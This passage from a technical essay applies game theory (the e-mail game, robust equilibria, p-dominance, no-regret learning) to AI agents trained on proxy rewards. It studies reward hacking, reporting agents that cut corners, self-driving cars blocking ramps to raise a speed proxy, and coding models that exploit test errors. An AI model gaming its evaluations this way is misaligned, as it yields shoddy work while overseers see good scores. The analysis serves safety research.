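Game A has no threshold, because H is strictly dominant there, and an error of 0.5 is too small to create one.

### The e-mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed how far doubt about payoffs can spread. Two players have to coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007) gives a version with the payoffs below, where θ is 2/5 or −2/5 with equal probability.

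| Own action | Other's action | Payoff if θ = 2/5 | Payoff if θ = −2/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 2/5 | −2/5 |
| Attack | No Attack | −3/5 | −7/5 |
| No Attack | Either | 0 | 0 |

If θ is −2/5, No Attack is strictly dominant. If θ is 2/5 and this is common knowledge, the game resembles Game B. It has two strict equilibria, one in which both players attack and one in which neither does, and Attack is a best reply when the other player attacks with probability at least 3/5.

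Player 1 observes θ. If θ is 2/5, Player 1's computer sends a message to Player 2's computer. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. The network loses each message with probability 1/2, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each player sees how many messages its own computer has sent and received, then chooses an action.

1. When θ is −2/5, Player 1 knows it and does not attack.
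2. When Player 2 has received nothing, either θ is −2/5 (probability 1/2) or θ is 2/5 and the network lost the first message (probability 1/4). The first case is twice as likely, so Player 2 gives it probability 2/3. Attacking would earn at most 2/3 × (−7/5) + 1/3 × 2/5 = −4/5, so Player 2 does not attack.
3. When Player 1 has sent one message and had no reply, it knows that θ is 2/5. Either the network lost the message (1/4) or it lost the reply (1/8). With probability 2/3, then, Player 2 has received nothing and will not attack. Attacking would earn at most 2/3 × (−3/5) + 1/3 × 2/5 = −4/15, so Player 1 does not attack.
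4. When Player 2 has received one message and nothing since, it knows that θ is 2/5 and that Player 1 knows it. But with probability 2/3 its reply never arrived, which leaves Player 1 in the position of step 3. Player 2 does not attack either.

The same calculation applies after every further message. After twenty messages, both players know that θ is 2/5, each knows that the other knows it, and so on through many layers, yet neither attacks.

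A more reliable network would not help. If it lost only 1% of messages, a player waiting for a reply would still think its own message slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply (50.3% to 49.7%), because a reply can be lost only if the message arrived. The other player therefore attacks with probability at most 49.7%, which is below the threshold of 3/5. A lower loss rate also strengthens the first step of the argument, because a player who has received nothing becomes more confident that the other game is on. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, *Rubinstein's Proof*, that player weighs a probability of 0.51 that the other game is on against 0.49ε that a message was lost, where ε is the loss rate.

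Weinstein and Yildiz also reverse the example. If the other possible value of θ is 6/5 instead of −2/5, Attack is dominant there, and the same chain of reasoning makes both players attack whatever their message count. This time the result depends on the high loss rate, which gives a probability of 2/3, above the 3/5 needed to make a player attack. With a loss rate of 1%, the probability would be only 50.3%. Uncertainty about θ therefore leads to No Attack more easily than to Attack.

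### When the stated payoffs are almost certainly right

In the e-mail game, the payoffs with θ = 2/5 apply only half the time. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, ask which equilibria survive when the stated payoffs almost always apply. Their ε-elaboration of a game keeps the same players and actions, and with probability 1 − ε every player has the stated payoffs and knows its own payoffs. In the remaining cases the payoffs can be anything. Players may receive private signals, correlated in any way, about which case has arisen. An equilibrium is robust if, for small enough ε, every ε-elaboration has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium that produces nearly the same distribution of actions.

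Unlike δ, which limits the size of an error but lets it occur every time, this measure allows huge errors as long as they are rare.

A construction that Kajii and Morris use for a simple coordination game also works for Game B. The states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. State 0 has a probability of 1%, and each later state is 1% less likely than the one before. In state 0, Agent 2's rewards make cutting corners a dominant strategy. In every other state, both agents have the rewards of Game B. Agent 1 can't tell state 0 from state 1, or 2 from 3, and so on. Agent 2 recognises state 0 but can't tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and so on.

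In state 0, Agent 2 cuts corners. When Agent 1 knows only that the state is 0 or 1, it gives state 0 a probability of 50.3%, so it expects honesty with a probability below 1/2 and cuts corners. When Agent 2 knows only that the state is 1 or 2, it gives state 1 a probability of 50.3%. Agent 1 cuts corners in that state, so Agent 2 does too. The same reasoning applies to each later state, so both agents always cut corners, even though both have the rewards of Game B 99% of the time. This happens even if state 0 is made rarer, because the probability of the lower state always stays just above 1/2. If honesty is dominant in state 0 instead, both agents are honest in every state by the same argument. So Game B has no robust equilibrium.

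Having only one equilibrium is not enough either. Kajii and Morris give an example with three players, who each choose Heads, Tails or Safe. Besides its own choice, Player 1's payoff depends only on Player 3's choice, Player 3's on Player 2's, and Player 2's on Player 1's. Safe always earns 1/4. Heads or Tails earns 1 if that other player shows the opposite face, −1 if it shows the same face, and 0 if it plays Safe. Three players in a circle can't all show the opposite face to the player they respond to, and against an even mix of Heads and Tails either face earns 0 on average, less than Safe's 1/4. All three playing Safe is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. It is strict, with a margin of 1/4, so it remains an equilibrium under any reward error below 1/8.

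In the perturbed game, Heads is dominant for Player 3 in states 0 and 1, and Tails is dominant for Player 2 in state 0. Player 1 can't distinguish states 0, 1 and 2, and assigns a probability of at least 2/3 to Player 3 playing Heads. Any probability above 5/8 makes Tails better than Safe, so Player 1 plays Tails. In states 1 to 3, Player 2 then assigns a probability of at least 2/3 to Player 1 playing Tails, and so plays Heads. The same reasoning applies to each player in turn around the circle. No player chooses Safe in any state, however unlikely the first two states are. Each player's choice beats the next best by at least 1/12, so the result would hold even if players accepted slightly less than the optimum.

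### p-dominance

Kajii and Morris showed that an equilibrium is robust if it is p-dominant for some probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, one for each player, that sum to less than 1. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player i's action is a best reply whenever that player assigns probability at least pᵢ to all the others playing their equilibrium actions. Every pᵢ can be 0 if the equilibrium is in dominant strategies, but for other pure Nash equilibria they may have to be as high as 1.

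The proof follows doubt as it spreads. At first, only the cases with wrong payoffs are excluded, and these have probability ε. Then come the cases in which some player gives less than pᵢ to the payoffs being right, then those in which some player gives less than pᵢ to the remaining cases, and so on. If the thresholds sum to less than 1, the total excluded probability is at most

ε × (1 − smallest pᵢ)/(1 − sum of the pᵢ).

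In the remaining cases, the stated payoffs are "common p-belief", which means that each player i believes in them with probability at least pᵢ, believes with at least that probability that every player does, and so on. Some equilibrium then has everyone play as the guarantee requires in all of these cases. If the thresholds pᵢ sum to 1 or more, some information structures leave no such cases, however small ε is.

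In Game B, each agent's threshold for honesty is 1/2. The two thresholds sum to exactly 1, so the condition fails, and the same is true of (C,C). If the reward for H against H rises from 5 to 5.5, the gain g becomes 2.5, each threshold falls to 2/4.5 = 4/9, and the sum is 8/9. The condition then holds, and the formula limits the excluded probability to 5ε. If both agents have the stated rewards 99% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which both are honest at least 95% of the time. But there may be other equilibria, and the theorem doesn't establish which one the agents will play.

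The extra half point leaves little room for reward error. If the rewards are also off by δ in the worst direction, each threshold becomes (2 + 2δ)/4.5, and their sum stays below 1 only while δ is less than 0.125. The margin rule alone would allow any error below 1.25 in this game, so an equilibrium that has to withstand both kinds of error tolerates a tenth as much reward error under this condition.

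Kajii and Morris point out that the condition becomes harder to meet with more agents. With five agents, the average threshold must be below 1/5, so agents must generally be willing to be honest even when they think the other four probably won't all be. If honesty is dominant, every threshold is zero, so the condition holds for any number of agents.

Kajii and Morris show that, apart from ties, exactly one equilibrium is robust in games with two players and two actions each. If there are two pure equilibria, the robust one is risk-dominant, which in these games means its two thresholds sum to less than 1. At θ = 2/5 in the e-mail game, each player's threshold is 2/5 for No Attack and 3/5 for Attack, so No Attack is risk-dominant. If there is only one pure equilibrium, it is robust because at least one player has a dominant action. An example is the variant of Game A in which Agent 1's reward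 for H against C falls from 4 to 0, where Agent 1's threshold is 1/3 and Agent 2's is 0.

### Beliefs that agree to any finite depth

Weinstein and Yildiz instead measure closeness by what the players believe when they act, starting with their beliefs about the payoffs, then their beliefs about each other's beliefs about the payoffs, and so on. Two situations are close if these beliefs nearly agree up to some high order. They use this standard because an observer can check only finitely many orders, and the players themselves may not have worked out more than that.

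Their theorem concerns rationalizable actions, those left after repeatedly removing every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the remaining actions. In Game B, both H and C are rationalizable. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that, for any rationalizable action and any order k, there are beliefs almost identical to the original ones through order k under which that action is the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one after further small changes in beliefs. The theorem assumes that every action is strictly dominant under some conceivable payoffs, a condition they call richness.

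In Game B, the construction starts with an agent that is wrongly certain that the rewards make cutting corners dominant. A second agent is certain that the rewards are those of Game B, but also certain that its partner is the first agent. It expects its partner to cut corners, so it does too. A third agent is certain of Game B and certain that its partner is the second agent, so it is also certain that its partner is certain of Game B, yet it still cuts corners. After k steps, an agent's beliefs match common knowledge of Game B through k orders, and cutting corners is still its only rationalizable action. If the chain starts instead with an agent for whom honesty is dominant, honesty is the only rationalizable action.

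The first chain would still work if the reward for (H,H) were 5.5, or even 50, because C would still be the better reply to a corner-cutter. So the theorem also undermines the risk-dominant equilibrium, which Kajii and Morris found robust. It applies equally to any other rule for choosing between equilibria, such as picking the one best for both players. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that the only robust predictions are those that hold for every rationalizable strategy.

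This result doesn't apply to games that dominance solves, because they have only one rationalizable outcome. In Game A, the second agent in the chain would work honestly even though it expected its partner to cut corners, so the chain would stop there. In the variant where only Agent 2 has a dominant action, Agent 1 needs one more order of correct beliefs. It works honestly if it is certain of the rewards and certain that Agent 2 knows them too, but it may cut corners if it is certain that Agent 2 is mistaken about them. Agent 1 still works honestly if it has small doubts at either order, and beliefs at higher orders don't matter.

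### Are such beliefs contrived?

Kajii and Morris show that every strict equilibrium is robust if the number of states has a fixed limit or if the players' signals are independent. These results lend some support to the objection that nobody reasons through twenty layers of belief and that the information structures in these examples are too artificial to matter. Kajii and Morris reply that a limit of M states rules out the examples only when ε is much smaller than 1/M. They also argue that assuming independent signals excludes the problem by assumption, because a player then learns nothing from its own signal about what others have learned.

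Kajii and Morris also discuss the view, which they attribute to Rubinstein and others, that players with limited reasoning may behave as if payoffs were common knowledge. They see no reason to presume this. They suggest that when someone has announced the payoffs publicly, such players might sensibly choose an efficient or otherwise obvious equilibrium. Without an announcement, the players might sensibly choose an action that is part of an equilibrium whatever the details of their information. The second part of this rule does not help players choose an action in Game B, because no equilibrium there is robust.

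Weinstein and Yildiz answered this objection in later work on the theorem. They showed that the perturbed beliefs can come from a finite model in which all players share a common prior, so the result doesn't require an infinite model or players who start from inconsistent probabilities.

Ordinary measurement noise can also leave players with only one rationalizable action. In an example by Carlsson and van Damme that Weinstein and Yildiz recount, two players face the payoffs of the e-mail game, but θ can take a range of values, including some below 0 and some above 1. Each player sees θ with a little private noise, a setup economists call a global game. When the noise is small, the only rationalizable action is No Attack after a signal below 1/2 and Attack after a signal above it. The players therefore choose the risk-dominant action without anyone having to design a strange chain of beliefs.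 Game B, where g equals l, corresponds to the borderline value of 1/2. Weinstein and Yildiz add an example based on work by Morris and Shin in which the players also see a public signal. For a player whose private signal is near 2/5, the only rationalizable action can be either Attack or No Attack, depending on the public signal.

The e-mail result holds under some changes to the game but not others. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that it still holds when messages are timed more realistically and when there are more players. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players symmetrically. The players can then coordinate on the riskier but more rewarding action if messages fail rarely enough.

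Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, raises a different objection, that the richness assumption is often too demanding. In an auction, it means allowing for states in which an absurd bid is dominant, so bidders cannot assume that the others are rational or know the rules. But Penta also shows that much weaker assumptions often lead to the same result. In his example, two people each propose a quantity of a public good from 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and the average takes effect. Only the proposals 0 and 1 can be dominant, yet small changes in beliefs can select any rationalizable proposal.

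Some restrictions help in Game B. If it is common knowledge that an agent with an honest partner always gets a higher reward from honesty than from cutting corners, then honesty is always rationalizable. No chain of doubts about rewards can then make cutting corners the only rationalizable action, though mutual corner-cutting may still be an equilibrium.

Weinstein and Yildiz also accept that their result is limited to situations in which no commonly known process produced the players' beliefs. If the players instead share a prior that gives real weight to common knowledge of the payoffs, long chains of messages are rare by comparison. An observer who finds that the players' beliefs agree through many orders can then be nearly certain that the payoffs are common knowledge, and can use a stronger rule to predict which equilibrium they will play.

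## When agents keep to the equilibrium and the designer still loses

Suppose the agents know each other's rewards and play an equilibrium of the proxy game without mistakes. The designer gets the true payoff of that behaviour, which can be low even when the equilibrium is in dominant strategies.

### Dominance of the wrong action

A grader may score work as good because it looks finished. Suppose this error adds 4 to the reward for cutting corners, whatever the partner does. The same error made cutting corners dominant in Game A. The table compares the proxy rewards with the true payoffs in both games.

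| Own action | Partner's action | Game A, proxy | Game A, true | Game B, proxy | Game B, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | H | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| H | C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | C | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Cutting corners is now strictly dominant in both games, so the robustness of a dominance guarantee works against the designer. An agent cuts corners whatever it expects of its partner and whatever its partner's rewards are. In Game A, cutting corners earns at least 1 more than honest work, so further reward errors below 0.5 can't make honest work the better choice. Game B loses its good equilibrium, (H,H), leaving (C,C) as the only equilibrium.

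The designer can't detect the loss from the scores. In Game A, each agent scores 5 when both cut corners, the same as two honest agents would, but the true payoff is 1 instead of 5. In Game B, the score rises from 5 to 6 while the true payoff falls from 5 to 2.

### Small regret and a large loss

An agent's individual regret is the largest increase in true payoff it could get by deviating alone. The 2δ bound limits this regret, but the designer cares about the overall result, measured here by the two agents' total true payoff.

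In the earlier example, the proxy lowers the reward for H against H from 5 to 3.9 and raises the reward for C against H from 3 to 4.1. The reward error is 1.1, so no agent's regret can exceed 2.2.

| True game | Play under the proxy | Largest individual regret | True total | Designer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | One agent honest, one not | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Game B | Both cut corners | 0 | 4 | 6 |

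The designer loses more in Game B, where neither agent has any regret. If only one agent switched to honest work, its true payoff would fall from 2 to 0. Both agents would have to switch to recover the lost 6 points, and individual regret doesn't count changes that two agents make together.

The loss can also be large when δ is tiny. If the true payoff for C against H in Game B were 4.98 instead of 3, errors of 0.011 in the same two entries would make cutting corners dominant, and the total would again fall from 10 to 4.

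This can't happen with a single agent whose true payoff is the designer's value, because the agent's regret then equals the designer's loss. If the agent maximises a proxy with error δ, the designer therefore loses at most 2δ. People used to training single agents may wrongly expect a small reward error to guarantee a small loss when there are several agents.

One possible remedy is to reward every agent for the group's total. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) learns a reward for each agent from preference data and trains all agents on the sum. It proves that a Nash equilibrium under the learned sum is an ε-Nash equilibrium under the true one, with ε shrinking to zero as the data grows. However, games with a shared payoff can also have bad equilibria. If both agents in Game B receive the total, each gets 10 when both work honestly, 4 when both cut corners,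 and 3 when only one does. (C,C) is still an equilibrium because an agent that switches to honest work alone gets 3 instead of 4.

### Why learned rewards rarely come with a bound

All these calculations assume that δ is known. Developers often train a reward model on human ratings and measure its average error on outputs like those in the training data. This average can be low even when δ equals 1, because, as noted earlier, a single kind of wrong program with a score of 1 is enough to make δ equal to 1. If such programs make up 1 in 1,000 of the outputs and the reward model is otherwise exact, its average error is 0.001. An agent that learns to write only such programs gets a perfect score but never solves a task, which is the largest possible loss for the designer.

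In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies that are safe without any bound on their error. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

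The safe proxy in this example stops being safe once the robot can randomise. If the robot cleans the attic half the time and nothing otherwise, its proxy and true rewards are both 0.5. If it always cleans only the kitchen, its proxy reward is 0 and its true reward is 1. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If policies can randomise freely and the true reward is not constant, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and then follow either the best or the worst policy. As the probability of choosing the best policy rises, both expected rewards rise linearly. Any other policy has the same true reward as some mixture of these two policies, and the same proxy reward as some mixture.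 If the two mixtures differ, a mixture between them is better than the policy on one reward and worse on the other, which makes the proxy hackable. For an unhackable proxy, the two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

This result still holds when the policies are limited to near-optimal or nearly deterministic ones. But for a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true ranking.

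Unhackability is a stricter condition than a designer with a game-theoretic guarantee needs, because it applies to every pair of policies, not just pairs that include the guaranteed one. A proxy that gives the robot 1 for cleaning the attic and 0.2 for each of the other two rooms is hackable, but the robot still maximizes it by cleaning all three. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

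Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject a uniform error bound because many realistic proxies differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. They require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, such as a model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

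In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward depends on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under ordinary driving. When trained to maximise the proxy, the self-driving cars learn to block the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic already on the motorway speeds up while the cars stuck on the ramps wait indefinitely.

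Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true gain over the base policy. If ρ is the correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)].

The term χ² measures how far the new policy's states and actions depart from those of the base policy. For a policy that always does something the base policy did with probability q, χ² is 1/q − 1. If the correlation is 0.9 and q is 50%, a proxy gain above 0.44 standard deviations guarantees some true gain, but if q is 1%, the proxy gain has to exceed 4.3 standard deviations for the same guarantee.

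The bound suggests penalising departures from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested several such penalties in five settings, and the table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the best penalty | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
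| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |

Optimising the proxy alone gave worse results than the base policy in every setting, and adding the best penalty gave better ones. However, these results are for the best of several penalty strengths, and picking it requires the true reward. In the chatbot setting, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it because they found that a policy could hack it too, given enough optimisation.

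*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds on this definition. It uses feedback to correct the proxy and proves that the best policy under the corrected proxy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. This rules out hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but the policy may still earn much less true reward than the best possible policy.

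These results concern one agent, and the correlation bound weakens quickly when applied to a group. Suppose five agents, acting independently under the base policy, each take a certain action a tenth of the time. If training makes all five take it every time, they always do together what they did together only once in 100,000 rounds under the base policy. With a correlation of 0.9, the bound then guarantees a true gain only if the proxy gain exceeds 138 standard deviations.

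The single-agent definition of hacking can also miss a failure that arises between agents. If two agents are each independently honest 95% of the time, Game B's rewards have a correlation of about 0.71 with Game A's, and each agent's true payoff in Game A averages 4.85. An optimiser that controlled both agents would choose (H,H) in Game B, raising the true payoff to 5, so the proxy is not hackable by this definition. But two agents that each pursue their own reward may settle on (C,C), where the true payoff is 1.

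### Which rewards the data has to cover

A reward model fitted only to logs of equilibrium play can assign almost any reward to actions off the equilibrium path. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) identifies the data needed to learn a Nash equilibrium when one player's gain is the other's loss. The data must cover the equilibrium and every combination in which one player alone deviates from it, a condition called unilateral concentration. The paper proves that this condition is sufficient and that no weaker condition on the data is enough.

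Their proof uses two small games in which Player 1 wants a high number and Player 2 a low one.

| Player 1's action | Player 2's action | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | b₁ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a₁ | b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | b₁ | 0 | 1 |
| a₂ | b₂ | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) in the first game and (a₂, b₂) in the second. If the data covers every combination except (a₂, b₁), an algorithm cannot tell the games apart, however much data it has. Whatever strategies an algorithm chooses, the players' combined gain from deviating is at least 0.25 in one of the games.

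Learning an optimal policy for a single agent requires less data coverage than learning an equilibrium. The data only has to cover one optimal policy, because an algorithm can assume low rewards for everything the data lacks and still find a policy about as good. In a game, assuming a low reward for an untested deviation makes the equilibrium look stable without evidence that it is. *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022) therefore combines a low estimate for the strategy being tested with a high estimate for deviations. It shows that unilateral coverage, meaning data on the equilibrium and on every deviation from it by one player, is also sufficient with many players whose interests partly align. The data required grows with the sum of the players' numbers of actions, not their product. For five agents with three actions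 each, the sum is 15 and the product is 243.

A dominance claim needs wider data coverage than an equilibrium claim. Suppose the programming agents' data covers (H,H) and each agent's deviation from it, and shows an agent's own rewards as 5 for H against H, 3 for C against H and 4 for H against C. This establishes that (H,H) is an equilibrium, but not whether honesty is dominant, because the reward for C against C is missing. If that reward is 1, the game is Game A and honesty is dominant. If it is 4.5, honesty is not dominant, and (C,C) is a second equilibrium.

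With five agents and three actions each, a pure Nash claim needs data on 11 combinations of actions, namely the equilibrium and each agent's two deviations from it. A dominance claim for even one agent needs data on all 243, unless a known formula supplies some of the rewards. Cui and Du call coverage of every combination "uniform concentration", but they don't discuss dominance.

Collecting fresh data during training only partly helps with these requirements. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* gathers preferences on the agents' current behaviour, so its data comes mostly from the situations they visit most, but its theorem assumes data on all relevant situations. As agents settle on honest behaviour, deviations become rare. If five agents each independently deviate 5% of the time, exactly one deviates in about 20% of rounds, while all five deviate together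 in about one round in 3.2 million. Ordinary exploration may therefore provide enough data for a Nash claim long before it provides enough for a dominance claim.

Preference data must cover the situations that matter, and the compared runs must also differ in every relevant feature. This is because, as Nika and colleagues point out, raters' choices reveal only differences in reward between two runs. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested the effect of coverage in three simple simulated worlds and a cooperative cooking game. Adding trivial runs to expert demonstrations significantly improved the trained agents' performance, even though the added runs showed poor play.

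Copying behaviour directly requires no reward model, but it still requires off-path data. *Matching Multiple Experts* shows that in general games over many steps, even copies with zero imitation error may not form a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that deviates can lead the others into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) describes the need to cover deviations as a fundamental difference between single-agent and multi-agent learning.

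### Effort on what the evaluation measures

Some reward errors arise because the evaluation omits part of what the designer wants. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when this does harm, using a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, limited resources produce several valuable features, and the proxy includes only some of them. If increasing any feature always uses more resources, fully optimising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

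Optimising a proxy is not always worse than doing nothing. In Neth's example, the true value is x + y and the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can be negative, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimising the proxy ends near x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of about 4.25, while the best attainable is about 6.64. The designer loses about 1.75 if the starting point is x = y = 3, but gains about 0.25 if it is x = y = 2. Neth shows that the designer is certain to end up worse off than at the start in the long run if some omitted feature matters so much that the starting point is better than every outcome in which that feature is at its minimum.

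Economists study a related problem in employment contracts. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several tasks, agents shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the argument to AI systems. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, each with diminishing returns. The evaluation measures only some of them. The agent acts as if it gave a measured dimension the weight

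λ × (weight in the evaluation) + (1 − λ) × (weight for the designer),

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives its behaviour. An unmeasured dimension gets only the second term. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into unmeasured dimensions than the designer would want, that it usually puts in less, and that the designer always ends up below the best attainable result.

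Suppose a coding agent divides its effort between passing tests and making its code easy to maintain. The quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The designer values both equally, so the best split is 50–50, but the evaluation gives tests a weight of 1 and ignores maintainability. If λ is 0.8, the agent's weights are 1 for tests and 0.2 for maintainability. Effort is proportional to the squares of these weights, so 96% goes to tests and 4% to maintainability, and the designer gets 17% less than the best split would give. If λ is 0.1, the split is 55–45 and the loss is 0.14%, so the distortion can be negligible even though it may be inevitable in this model.

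Wang and Huang call the outcome an equilibrium, but their model has only one agent, which faces a fixed evaluation. The agent's reward doesn't depend on other agents, so if several such agents work side by side, the distorted split is a strictly dominant strategy for each of them, just as cutting corners was under the 4-point bonus.

The measured task crowds out the unmeasured one because the agent's effort budget is fixed. With λ at 0.8, doubling the evaluation's weight on tests reduces the share of effort on maintainability from 3.8% to 1.2%. If the agent could use as much effort as it liked, with each unit lowering its payoff by the same amount, a higher reward for tests would not reduce its effort on maintainability. Wang and Huang justify the budget by noting that computation is always finite, but an agent that finishes its work with time or computation to spare need not trade one task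 against the other. Some effort also serves both tasks, as when careful reasoning makes a program both correct and clear, and Wang and Huang accept that this weakens the distortion.

Even without a fixed budget, effort on maintainability would be only 4% of what the designer wants, entirely because λ is 0.8. Wang and Huang assume this weight rather than deriving it from how training works. They suggest estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. Using a single λ for all dimensions is a strong assumption, because training might erode a model's concern for brevity but not its concern for accuracy. Wang and Huang also assume that the evaluation correctly measures the dimensions it covers, but the coding models that Hu and colleagues trained exploited errors in the tests.

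A limited evaluation doesn't make distortion inevitable by itself, either. In Wang and Huang's model, the designer's objective is a weighted sum of all the dimensions of quality, so a single score with the same weights would cause no distortion. They argue that a single overall score can't help because one number loses most of the information about quality, but their result depends on the further assumption that some dimensions don't affect the score at all.

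Wang and Huang also propose an index to predict where an agent will misdirect its effort. It divides the agent's weight on each dimension by the designer's weight. They state that, when all dimensions have the same returns to effort, a measured dimension with an index below 1 gets too little effort. The coding example contradicts this. If λ is 0.8 and the evaluation's weight on tests is 0.5, the index is 0.6 for tests and 0.2 for maintainability, yet the agent puts 90% of its effort into tests when 50% would be best. With a fixed budget, only the ratios between the indices matter, so a designer should compare them with one another rather than with 1.

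A second result concerns agents with many tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a tenth of all pairs interact, 10 tools give about 15 dimensions and 100 tools give 595. A designer who can evaluate one dimension per tool then covers about 69% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 17% with 100. These percentages weight every dimension equally. If most interactions matter little, the unmeasured share of the designer's value may grow much more slowly. Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose giving the same model more and more tools and checking whether quality falls on dimensions the evaluation omits.

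## Whether training reaches the guaranteed behaviour

A designer can see that honesty is dominant by comparing all the rewards in a payoff table, but an AI system in training starts without that table. It tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour, usually while the other agents are adjusting too. Whether it reaches the guaranteed behaviour depends on the game, the learning rule and the feedback the rule uses.

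### Regret and dominant strategies

A learner's regret over T rounds, Reg(T), is the total reward it would have received by always playing the single best action in hindsight, minus the total it did receive, assuming the other agents' actions stayed the same. For a no-regret learner, the average regret per round, Reg(T)/T, tends to zero as T grows.

Suppose s is strictly dominant with margin m, and the learner plays something else in K of the T rounds. In each of those rounds, s would have earned at least m more. Playing s throughout would therefore have earned at least mK more in total, and the best fixed action does at least as well as s. So Reg(T) ≥ mK, and the share of rounds spent on other actions is

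K/T ≤ Reg(T)/(mT).

In Game A, where the margin m is 2, a learner with a regret of 200 over 10,000 rounds cuts corners in at most 1% of them. The margin is measured in the proxy reward, because that is what the learner receives. A reward error of 0.5 can halve the margin to 1, and a learner with the same regret could then cut corners in up to 2% of rounds. These bounds hold whatever the other agents do, even if they are learning, making mistakes or following faulty rewards.

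*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews rules that achieve low regret. One rule, exponential weights, picks actions at random, giving exponentially more weight to those with higher past rewards. With k actions and rewards between 0 and h, its expected regret per round over T rounds is at most 2h√(ln k/T), whatever the other agents do. For Game A, this bound allows corner-cutting in at most 4.2% of rounds when T is 10,000 and 0.42% when T is a million.

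Under strict dominance, even a crude rule works. "Follow the leader" always picks the action that has earned the most so far. Hartline shows that it fails badly when the better action keeps changing, but a strictly dominant action earns more in every round, so it leads after the first round and stays ahead. Both rules, however, require the learner to see what every action would have earned in each round, including those it did not take.

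Iterated dominance supports a weaker version of the bound. In the variant of Game A where Agent 1 gets 0 instead of 4 for honest work beside a corner-cutter, suppose each agent has a regret of 200 over 10,000 rounds. Agent 2 loses 3 whenever both cut corners, so this can happen in at most 66 rounds. Agent 1 loses 2 when it cuts corners beside an honest partner and gains 1 when it does so beside a corner-cutter. It can therefore cut corners in at most about 200 rounds, or 2%, while Agent 2 is still limited to 1%. The mistakes allowed at each step of elimination loosen the bounds at later steps in the same way. For weak dominance, m is zero and the bound gives no limit.

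### Where learning leads without dominance

No-regret learning does not generally lead to a Nash equilibrium. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) states the classical result that if all players have low regret, their average joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player would gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed action. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies do approach a Nash equilibrium.

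A coarse correlated equilibrium can include plenty of unwanted behaviour. Suppose the two agents in Game B alternate, both working honestly in odd rounds and both cutting corners in even ones. Each averages 3.5. An agent that switched to always working honestly or always cutting corners would average 2.5, so neither has any regret, even though half the work is shoddy. The regret bound rules out such a pattern in Game A.

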